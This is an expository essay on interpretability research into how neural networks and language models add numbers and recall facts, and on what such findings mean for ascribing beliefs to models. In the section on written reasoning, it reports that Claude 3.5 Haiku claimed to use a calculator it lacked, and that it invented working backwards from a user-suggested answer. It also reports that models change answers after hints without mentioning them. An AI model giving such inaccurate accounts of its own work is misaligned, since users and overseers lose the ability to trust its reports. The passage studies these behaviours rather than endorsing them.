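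The Pizza network also had three other circles, which give c the score −cos(w(a−b)) cos w(a+b−c). This score is strongest for the pairs (a, b) where the Pizza score is weakest. With all six circles, the network got every sum right. The extra circles contributed little by the end of training, and alone would have got only 16.7 per cent of sums right. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they formed early to make up for Pizza's weakness, and that later training made them less important.

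### Telling the methods apart

The networks' answers don't reveal which method they use, so Zhong and colleagues devised other tests. One of these, gradient symmetry, measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. In Pizza, only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so the same change to either has the same effect. In Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other.

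Another test uses the logit of the right answer, which depends on how far apart a and b are in Pizza but not in Clock. Distance irrelevance is the average variation in this logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its variation among all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference between the inputs accounts for nearly all the variation.

| Measurement | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
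|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Method, according to Zhong and colleagues | Pizza | Clock |

They also isolated each main circle in the Pizza network and compared all of its logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. (The wrong formula does this well because both contain cos w(a+b−c).)

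This is strong evidence that the network with constant attention uses Pizza. The evidence that the other network uses Clock is weaker. If the Clock formula held exactly, gradient symmetry would average about 0 over all combinations of inputs and outputs, so a value of 33 per cent suggests that the network is also doing something besides Clock.

Distance irrelevance also shows that the two networks are answer-equivalent only in the looser sense, since they have the same top choices but different scores. A stricter match is possible in principle. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on these circles, so the Pizza factor is never 0 and an engineer could add a stage that divides it out. The idealised Clock and Pizza would then have matching scores for every answer but still compute them differently.

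The type of attention influences which method a network learns but doesn't determine it. Zhong and colleagues trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention tended to learn Pizza and those with more tended to learn Clock, with a fairly sharp transition. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to reach Clock. After several tries, they also obtained a Pizza network with fully ordinary attention by making it eight times as wide as usual. They suggest that some networks may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

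Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that got every test sum right had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' criterion. The researchers left the rest for later work.

Networks that are organised differently often give different answers too. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained very small networks to add modulo 17, with two numbers in each embedding. Some arranged their embeddings in circles and used the Pizza algorithm, while others formed grids, often imperfect ones. Depending on the training settings, the circular networks averaged between 60 and 77 per cent on test sums and the others between 18 and 52 per cent. These networks show that training can lead to different layouts, but they don't help us compare models that agree on every answer.

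### A shared abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem is easiest to see with a product such as 91 = 7 × 13. To add 10 and 39 modulo 91, we can work with remainders. The two numbers leave remainders 3 and 4 when divided by 7. These add up to 7, so the answer must be divisible by 7. They leave remainders 10 and 0 when divided by 13, so the answer must leave remainder 10. The numbers below 91 that do so are 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. Only 49 is divisible by 7, so it is the answer. Each set of numbers with the same remainder is called a coset, and the method finds the one number in both cosets.

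This doesn't work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks instead use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. On the circle with frequency 17, the numbers closest to 49 are 42, 56, 35 and 4. On the circle with frequency 3, they are 29, 10, 9 and 30. Only 49 belongs to both groups. In a real network, a hidden unit responds most strongly in the middle of its group and less towards the edges. The network adds up these responses, and the right answer gets the highest total.

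The method needs surprisingly few circles. McCracken and colleagues consider m frequencies chosen at random, all equally strong, and ask when the right answer will beat every wrong one by more than δm, where m is also the right answer's score. They find that this happens with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

If ρ is 1/2 and δ is about 0.16, this becomes m > ln n. Five frequencies are then enough for n = 59, and nine for n = 4,999, the largest case they trained. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the result is an estimate rather than a guarantee. But the number of frequencies in their trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. An exception is a network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which uses all the available frequencies (29 for n = 59).

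They also report that networks trained to add modulo 66, where exact cosets exist because 66 is 2 × 3 × 11, learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than frequencies that don't. In many of the networks they tested, they could replace the hidden units with simple waves without losing any accuracy. This is good evidence that the networks have something in common beyond their answers.

McCracken and colleagues nevertheless accept that Clock and Pizza compute their scores with quite different circuits. They compare these to different implementations of breadth-first search, a standard method of searching a network of points that visits all the neighbours of a point, then the neighbours' neighbours, and so on.

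In an appendix, they place the shared algorithm at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves, not how it solves it. That level seems too high, because a table with 3,481 cells would solve the same problem without any circles or approximate cosets. The shared algorithm therefore partly describes how the networks reach their answers, though in less detail than the Clock and Pizza formulas do.

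### Whether trained networks use Clock at all

Later in 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that Clock does not occur in practice. They took the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and, for all 3,481 pairs of numbers, recorded the inputs to the hidden units associated with a single frequency. In a pure Clock network, these inputs should form a circle, because the network has already added the angles. In both networks, the inputs filled a disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation.

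They also offer a theorem to explain this. It assumes that each hidden unit in the first layer receives the sum of two waves, one that depends on a and one that depends on b. Under some assumptions about symmetry, the inputs to these units must then form a disc or a torus (the surface of a doughnut), so they can't form Clock's circle. Hundreds of further trained networks fitted this prediction. Networks with either type of attention mostly produced discs, and networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, produced tori.

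This explains why the supposed Clock network had a gradient symmetry well above 0. But the two types of network still differed on Zhong and colleagues' tests. On a scale where 0 means no difference, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured a distance between the types of 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetry, although some individual networks could not be classified by either test. They also found that, in the networks with ordinary attention, a few hidden units responded partly to the sum a + b, which is what multiplying coordinates would produce. The best description may be that both types average points, and the type with ordinary attention also does a little multiplication.

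Later papers describe the learned solutions differently. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies multiplication modulo a prime, cites Clock and Pizza as showing that one task can have several algorithmic solutions, but credits the 2025 work with unifying all the known addition algorithms. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) emphasises what the solutions share, and calls the circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

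*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) adds idealised networks whose hidden units use cosine waves, square waves, or square waves on the input side and cosine waves on the output side. It proves that all three approach perfect accuracy as the number of hidden units grows. Someone who counts Clock and Pizza as different routes because their scores have different formulas would have to decide whether a different wave shape also makes a different route.

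### Networks that combine permutations

A similar dispute concerns networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Applying one permutation after another has the same effect as applying a single permutation, which a network can learn to predict. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that such networks represent each permutation as a matrix, multiply the matrices, and compare the product with each possible answer. They saw Clock as a case of the same general method, since a rotation can also be written as multiplication by a matrix.

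Dashiell Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained under the same conditions and found that they used cosets instead. To see how that could work, suppose we are reordering five objects. The first permutation moves the object in place 1 to place 3, and the second moves the object in place 3 to place 5, so together they move the object in place 1 to place 5. Only 24 of the 120 possible permutations do that, and a few more facts of this kind narrow these to one.

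McCracken and colleagues say that this refutes the claim that Chughtai's method is universal. They are not neutral, because their approximate cosets generalise Stander's cosets. They conjecture that networks use cosets or approximate cosets for all groups, the family of mathematical structures that includes modular addition and permutations, but they have not tested the groups in between.

Chughtai's and Stander's methods are rival descriptions of the same kind of network, whereas Clock and Pizza were supposed to describe different networks. The rival descriptions are also more similar than they sound. We can write a permutation of five objects as a matrix of 0s and 1s, with a 1 in column 1 and row 3 if it moves the object in place 1 to place 3. Multiplying two such matrices combines "place 1 to place 3" with "place 3 to place 5" to give "place 1 to place 5". In this simple case, multiplying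 matrices is almost the same as combining facts about cosets. To choose between the descriptions, researchers have to look at finer details, such as which sets of permutations make each hidden unit respond.

### The same picture from differently organised networks

Some networks with matching outputs differ more plainly in how they are organised. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces an image, such as a skull. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same images.

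The two networks produced matching images but represented them differently internally. In the network that visitors had bred to draw the skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth and leave the rest of the face intact. Changes to the trained copy tended to distort the image in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues describe the bred network as having a unified representation, in which one part of the network controls one feature of the image. They call the other kind fractured, because several unconnected parts of the network handle a single feature, such as the symmetry of a face.

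The two skull networks resemble the column adder and the table, whose outputs also match until we alter a stored sum. Changing a weight gives clearer evidence of a difference in organisation than the gradient symmetry of the addition networks does, because anyone can see the effect in the picture. But this evidence covers only a few small networks, and it doesn't show how common fractured representations are in large ones.

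### Counting routes and ascribing beliefs

The number of routes to 10 + 39 = 49 depends on how much detail we include. All the addition networks that get every sum right compute the same function. If McCracken and colleagues are right, networks with either type of attention also use approximate cosets in the same way. The inputs to the hidden units form either a disc or a torus, so there are two routes if we classify networks by that shape. If we classify them by how much they multiply, there may be a continuous range of routes, like the series of adding machines with slightly different bases.

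These levels of detail matter for reports about reasons. Suppose we loosely count a strong response on one circle as a judgement that the answer is near 49 on that circle. Then we could say that the Clock network and the Pizza network each judge the answer to be 49 because of their judgements about several circles. This report would leave out the difference between adding angles and averaging points, which would belong to what Chalmers calls the mechanism log.

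There is little reason to think that small networks that can only do modular addition have beliefs, even in a loose sense. A belief should help explain many different actions, but the internal state that leads one of these networks to answer 49 explains only that answer.

It is also unclear what such a state would be a belief about. Doubling every number modulo 59 turns 10 + 39 = 49 into 20 + 19 = 39, which is also correct, and the same holds for all 3,481 sums. So every answer would still be right if we took the network's symbol for 10 to mean 20, its symbol for 39 to mean 19, and so on. Multiplying by any other number from 1 to 58 also works. The network learned its symbols only from these sums, so nothing in its training or its answers favours "It believes that 10 + 39 = 49" over "It believes that 20 + 19 = 39", or over any of the other 56 readings. A language model's training text, by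 contrast, also uses "10" and "39" in prices, dates and counts, where doubling them would turn true sentences into false ones.

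## Tracing how large language models reach an answer

For a network that only adds modulo 59, researchers can come close to writing a formula for every hidden unit. A commercial language model has far too many units for that, and a typical unit takes part in several unrelated computations. Researchers instead trace how the model reaches a particular answer. They look for internal states that seem to affect the answer, change them, and check whether the output changes as expected.

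In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, reaches its answers. Besides attention, the model has MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each token's list of numbers separately. Their hidden units, called neurons, are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute for these layers that has 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. The researchers then drew a graph of how the active features influenced each other and the answer.

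The substitute copies the original imperfectly, so a graph is only a hypothesis about how the model works. To test these hypotheses, the researchers suppressed or activated groups of features in the original model and checked how its output changed. They report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

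### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Its features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to features for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of endings, which leads to features for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

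The last-digit path looks up one-digit sums, much as the column adder does in its small table. The estimate takes the place of carrying a 1, which nothing in the graph does. It singles out 95, because 85 and 105 also end in 5 but are further from 92. If the model took the nearest number with the right ending, an estimate of 89 would lead it to answer 85, the same wrong answer as the column adder with the broken carry.

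Researchers at Anthropic tested the paths by suppressing parts of them. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. We would expect an 8 from adding 9 to 9. The pattern isn't exact. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2.

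The feature for endings in 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so predicting the year, 1995, requires adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature therefore helps explain the model's behavior in quite different tasks, unlike the states of a network that can only do modular addition.

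The model can also use a sum without giving it as an answer. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. But because the prompt shows another step, these features also feed into the multiplication, and the model answers 27.

### The method the model describes

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had reached 95, and it described the column adder's method, including carrying the 1. But the graph for its answer of 95 in this conversation contained the same features as before and showed no carrying.

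They suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until it predicted sums correctly, regardless of the method it used. It learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying.

The explanation is partly right, since the endings 6 and 9 did determine the last digit. A carrying step could also be among the mechanisms missing from the graph. But the suppression experiments support the two paths, and nobody has comparable evidence for a carry in this model.

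Even a correct explanation might not be a report of what happened inside the model. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives four criteria for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. This dependence must be internal to the model and not run through text it has already produced. Finally, the report must come from a representation of the state, not from translating the state directly into words.

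Suppose we attached a chatbot to the column adder and trained it on school textbooks. Asked how it added 36 and 59, it would correctly describe carrying. But it would give the same description if we replaced the column adder with the table, so the description would fail the second criterion. So we can't find out which route a system uses just by asking it.

### Helices and heuristics

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models with openly available weights on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

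All three represent a number *a* roughly as a point on a generalised helix, a curve that winds around several circles while also moving along a line. Its coordinates are

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

which a fixed matrix converts into the model's own activations. Each circle makes one full turn every *T* numbers. Adding the turns for 36 and 59 gives the following results.

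| Circle | 36 | 59 | Total | What the total shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 2 | 0 turns | 1/2 | 1/2 | the sum is odd |
| *T* = 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1, a full turn | the sum is a multiple of 5 |
| *T* = 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 1 and 5/10 | the sum ends in 5 |
| *T* = 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | the last two digits are 95 |

The table leaves out whole turns for 36 and 59. As in the small networks, having several circles helps to separate neighbouring numbers, which are only 3.6 degrees apart on the last circle but 36 degrees apart on the circle for *T* = 10. Telling 95 from 195 requires the straight coordinate.

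To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark applied a technique called activation patching. They ran the model on one sum, replaced its state for the first number with the state from another sum, and measured how much the logit for the other sum's answer rose. At the most effective layer, the real state raised the logit by 8.34 on average. A helix fitted to the state raised it by 7.21, about 86 per cent as much, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09.

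They then traced the computation through GPT-J. Attention copies the two helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Patching 11 of the 28 MLP layers had 95 per cent of the effect of patching all of them. With only 1 per cent of the neurons working normally, the model could complete 80 per cent of the prompts. Formulas made from waves and straight lines reproduced about 75 per cent of these neurons' performance.

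Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence for the helices that go into layers 14 to 18 and the helix that comes out. They suspect that these layers multiply coordinates, as in the Clock method for small networks, but their evidence for this is much weaker, and they could not isolate the multiplication.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a conclusion that sounds incompatible with this one. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of performance. They measured this by replacing the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average and checking how much of the correct answer's normalised logit remained.

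Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer were enough to keep arithmetic performance high, and that most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each active neuron slightly raises the logit of the right answer, and the model gives that answer because its total is the largest. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and say that it is neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation of whole sums.

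The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one kind of heuristic. They tested the matches by switching off all the neurons of one kind at a time. Accuracy started at about 95 per cent and fell by an average of 29 points on prompts that fitted the heuristic, and generally by less on other prompts. Several heuristics support each answer, so switching off one kind would not be expected to reduce accuracy to zero. The 91 per cent figure doesn't mean that simple rules describe these neurons exactly, because people chose the categories and a neuron needed only a 60 per cent overlap to count as a match.

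Slightly more neurons matched the questions the model got wrong than the ones it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was a little weaker. A lack of applicable heuristics therefore does not seem to explain the errors.

### Whether these findings conflict

Different models can't fully explain why the two studies differ, because both included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. To a large extent, the studies describe the same thing at different levels. For example, a neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a heuristic, and its activity is also a wave that repeats every 10 numbers.

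*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a later study of Llama 3.1 8B, shows how heuristics can combine into a computation more like trigonometry. It identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons there, that take part in addition across several tasks. The neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the sum's position on one circle, such as the circle for *T* = 2, 5 or 10.

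The study also shows why it is risky to infer a model's method from its representations. To find the month six months after August, Llama adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of 12, which might lead us to expect it to move halfway round the circle. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the internal state for a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases. It never output a month. Even when the model had answered the months question wrongly, the transfer revealed the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. For twenty months after October, for example, the model could reach 30 but fail to convert it to June.

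Researchers still partly disagree about how language models add. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't fit neatly on any of the circles, and Anthropic's researchers found features in Haiku, such as one for numbers beginning with 9, that waves describe poorly. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that Clock may be one of several methods, and they found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes an "algorithmic" camp and a "heuristic" camp, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account as an open problem.

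*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues against speaking of "the" addition circuit in Llama, because the circuit consists of parallel computations that determine the answer only in combination. This description also fits Haiku, where one computation indicates that the sum is near 92 and another that it ends in 5, and many sums meet either condition alone. It seems to be the best description of the current evidence, though it leaves open whether such a mixture amounts to a program.

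Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, investigated whether Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a more recent open model, carries when adding two-, four- and six-digit numbers. Probes could read from its activations whether a column should receive a carry. Dalton then tried to change the carry in 64 pairs of sums where this should alter exactly one digit of the answer. One method, which learns what part of the state to swap, produced the predicted answer in 12.5 per cent of pairs for the finished model. Swapping the whole state at a chosen layer and group of tokens never produced the predicted answer.

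Dalton acknowledges that the interventions may have missed the right place, or that the model may spread the carry over many states. The model may also have no separate carry to change. A model with Haiku's two paths would have an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, which together imply that the units column produced a carry. A probe could therefore detect a carry even though no state functioned as one.

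### Recalling a fact in two steps

A model can also reach the same fact by different routes. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It could have gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin, or used a stored shortcut from Dallas to Austin, perhaps learned because the two names often occur together in its training text.

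The graph contained features for Dallas, for Texas and for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the Texas features stayed largely the same, but the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

Replacing the intermediate step is a more direct test. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, so the model must be able to use the state to find the capital.

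The same graph also contained a shortcut, with direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features, so both routes supported the answer. The California experiment shows that the two-step route can override the shortcut, but it doesn't measure how much each route contributed without the intervention.

Detecting the intermediate step is weaker evidence that a model used it to reach the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models retrieved the intermediate item, such as Texas, but their later layers often failed to use it. The order in which items appear across layers is also an unreliable guide. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that items from later steps are often easier to detect than items from earlier ones, even in the first layers, whereas a simple two-step process should make Texas detectable in earlier layers than Austin.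 The paper suggests that the wording of the question can make the final answer more available before the model has worked through each step.

A single prompt about Dallas can't show how often models take the two-step route rather than a shortcut, and larger studies mostly measure how often models succeed. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models without letting them write out their reasoning. Depending on the model, they correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of questions that required two facts they knew. With four or more facts, success fell to 12 per cent or less. These scores don't show how many of the correct answers came from each route.

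Invented names are one way to exclude stored shortcuts, because a model can't have seen facts about them in training. When *ImplicitHop* supplied the facts in the prompt under invented names, all three models combined up to three facts at least 94 per cent of the time. So the models can combine facts internally, and much of their difficulty is in combining facts from memory.

Smaller models may not do even that. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters after training them on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said which other people were born in the same years. Answering the question required using one of these links. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the transformers did better, answering correctly about 50 per cent of the time, and most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens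 of unrelated text.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model that uses a chain of thought can write "Dallas is in Texas" and then read it back. This gives it another way to reach the same answer, if it uses what it has written.

Dalton compared the two ways of answering in Olmo and found that asking for step-by-step work raised the finished model's accuracy on sums by 6.2 percentage points over asking only for the answer. Two versions from earlier in training showed no significant gain, but the finished model's gain did not differ significantly from the earliest version's. The comparison covers only problems on which the model completed both responses, and the finished model sometimes kept writing without reaching an answer.

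Dalton also gave each version working that another had written. All three versions did better with the finished model's working, and they did about equally well when given the same working. Later training seems to have improved the working the model wrote more than its ability to use it.

Dalton tested which written steps mattered by preventing the model from attending to one step at a time and measuring how its predictions for later steps and the final answer changed. In the finished model, steps about carrying mattered more than randomly chosen steps, while repeating the question and formatting the text mattered little. So the written carrying steps affect the model's predictions, even though Dalton could not reliably control a carry inside the same model. But a large change in the predictions doesn't necessarily make the answer worse. The version just before the finished model was similarly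 sensitive to steps about carrying, without a comparable improvement in accuracy.

In other cases, the written steps don't show how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues describe three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

- Asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it would use the square root of 64, and the graph shows that it did.
- Asked for the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, though the method could have missed one.
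- In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

In the last case, the model worked backwards from the suggested answer, and when the researchers changed that answer, it changed its working to reach the new one. In the square root problem, a false suggestion did not change the result. The three examples show that Haiku's written steps can be genuine, invented or worked out backwards, but not how common each kind is. Dalton notes that earlier studies found models, including those trained specifically to reason, can change their answers in response to a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

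The detailed evidence about arithmetic and recall comes mainly from models that are no longer current. GPT-J dates from 2021, Pythia from 2023, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Llama models from 2024. The Olmo and *ImplicitHop* studies are more recent, but the Olmo study uses a fairly small model, and *ImplicitHop* measures whether models succeed without tracing how they reach their answers. Newer models may do addition or recall facts differently.

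### What a belief report could add

Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 amounts to a report that it believes the sum is 95 because it believes that 6 + 9 = 15 and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. That report would be true of the column adder. If the graph is right, a better report about Haiku is that it believes the sum is 95 because it believes the sum is near 92 and ends in 5.

For the Dallas question, imagine two models that give the same answers to every question about American geography. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the two-step model always goes through Texas, and the shortcut model goes straight to Austin. Both say "Texas" when we ask which state Dallas is in. It seems right to say that both believe, in the loose sense, that Dallas is in Texas. But consider this report:

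"It believes that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin because it believes that Dallas is in Texas."

The report is true only of the two-step model. If we changed that model's link from Dallas to point to California instead of Texas, it would answer "Sacramento". The same change in the shortcut model would affect its answers about where Dallas is, but it would still answer "Austin".

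We might also say that only the two-step model is judging that Dallas is in Texas while it works on the question. Its Texas features count as part of that judgement because the model goes on to use Texas as the state whose capital it needs. Active features alone would not be enough, because the word "Dallas" might also activate features for cowboys, and we would not conclude that the model was judging Dallas to be a cowboy.

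The plain report that a model believes that Dallas is in Texas could also distinguish the models, if shortcuts were widespread enough. Suppose the shortcut model had a separate stored answer for every question that depends on where Dallas is, such as who its state's governor is and which states are nearby. As with Block's machine, no single internal state would explain many of its answers, so the case for saying it believes that Dallas is in Texas would arguably be weak, even though its answers matched the other model's. If it had a shortcut for only one question, the case would be almost as strong as for the two-step model. There is no obvious number of shortcuts at which the belief would disappear.

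Haiku is harder to describe because it has both routes. Suppose the shortcut could still produce "Austin" with the Texas features suppressed. The belief about Texas would then have contributed to the answer without being necessary for it. The same can happen when a person who has memorized a capital also works it out. A report that uses "because" leaves open whether a reason was necessary or only helped, so two models with different mixtures of the routes could receive the same report.

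The models that know two facts but fail to combine them raise a different problem. If we say that a model believes that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, a listener will expect it to name Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. *ImplicitHop* suggests that this expectation will often be wrong when the model can't write out its reasoning. Lewis's idea that beliefs come in fragments fits these cases well, since each belief guides the answer to its own question but the model doesn't combine the two.

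## Tests with differently worded but equivalent questions

Someone who believes that Dallas is in Texas should also agree that Texas contains Dallas. Researchers can test a language model for this kind of agreement without examining its inner workings, by asking about the same fact in two forms and comparing the answers. If the model affirms one form and denies the other, it may have a belief so fine-grained that it covers only one of them. It may have a belief that doesn't depend on the wording, but have failed to retrieve it for one of the questions. Or it may have no belief about the fact, and produce different replies to different strings of words.

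### Hesperus, Phosphorus and Pierre

Philosophers have long argued about this pattern in people. Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for the evening star and the morning star. Someone who doesn't know that they are the same object might accept the sentence "Hesperus is a planet" and reject "Phosphorus is a planet". If the names were short for descriptions of how each appears in the sky, the two sentences would have different intensions. But Saul Kripke argued that a name picks out the same thing in every possible situation. If he is right, the sentences have the same intension, so intension can't distinguish what she believes from what she denies.

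Kripke's 1979 paper "A Puzzle about Belief" makes it harder to defend the reply that each name has a finer meaning. Pierre grows up in France, speaks only French, and hears that London is pretty, so he says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without realising that this is the city he had heard about. He now says "London is not pretty" but still says "Londres est jolie".

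Kripke needs two principles to produce the puzzle. The first is that a normal speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence believes what it expresses. The second is that a translation of a true sentence is also true. Pierre's assent in French gives us "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie", which translates as "Pierre believes that London is pretty". His assent in English gives us "Pierre believes that London is not pretty". Pierre therefore seems to contradict himself, even though he makes no mistake in reasoning.

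Giving sentences finer meanings doesn't obviously help, because "London" is the standard translation of "Londres". Moschovakis's calculus would presumably treat the two as synonyms, as it does "LA" and "Los Angeles". Another of Kripke's cases involves only one name. Peter has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician, and doesn't realise they are the same man. He affirms "Paderewski had musical talent" when thinking of the pianist and denies it when thinking of the politician. The sentence is the same both times, so the difference must be in Peter.

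Lewis concluded that the puzzle refutes a simple analysis of belief sentences, on which Pierre believes that London is pretty only if his belief rules out every situation in which London isn't pretty. He added that this analysis would require believers to know the essences of things, and Pierre doesn't know what makes a city London in every possible situation. According to *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, a popular alternative is to accept that people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues instead that we have no principled justification for ascribing either belief to Pierre, and some reason to think he has neither.

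If we ask Pierre to think harder, he will give the same answers, but if we tell him that Londres is London, he will see that one of them must be wrong. So we wouldn't say that he has trouble retrieving a belief. A forgetful person, by contrast, may need only a reminder or a little more time. This difference suggests some tests for language models.

| Test | Fine-grained belief, as in Pierre | Failure of retrieval | No belief |
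|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again in trivially different words | same answer | right answer some of the time | answer may change, with no clear favourite |
| Allow time to think, without new facts | no change | right answer more often | no reliable improvement |
| Say that both questions concern the same thing | answers come to agree, and so do answers to related questions | little improvement beyond that from a reminder | this answer may change, but related ones needn't |

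A real model may give mixed results, and a model may have settled beliefs on some subjects and none on others.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model saw 30 paraphrases of each fact. The name always came before the description for some of the invented people and always after it for others. The model then answered questions that it had not seen in training.

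| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps the order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The implanted facts therefore carried over to new wordings, but only in one direction. Using larger models, adding more training sentences, and including examples of other facts in both orders didn't help. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can reverse a fact when a sentence stating it is in the prompt.

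The researchers also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 celebrities. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. When given those parents, it named the child only 33 per cent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. When asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it replied that it didn't have that information, according to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026). GPT-4 may have learned in training to withhold personal information, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

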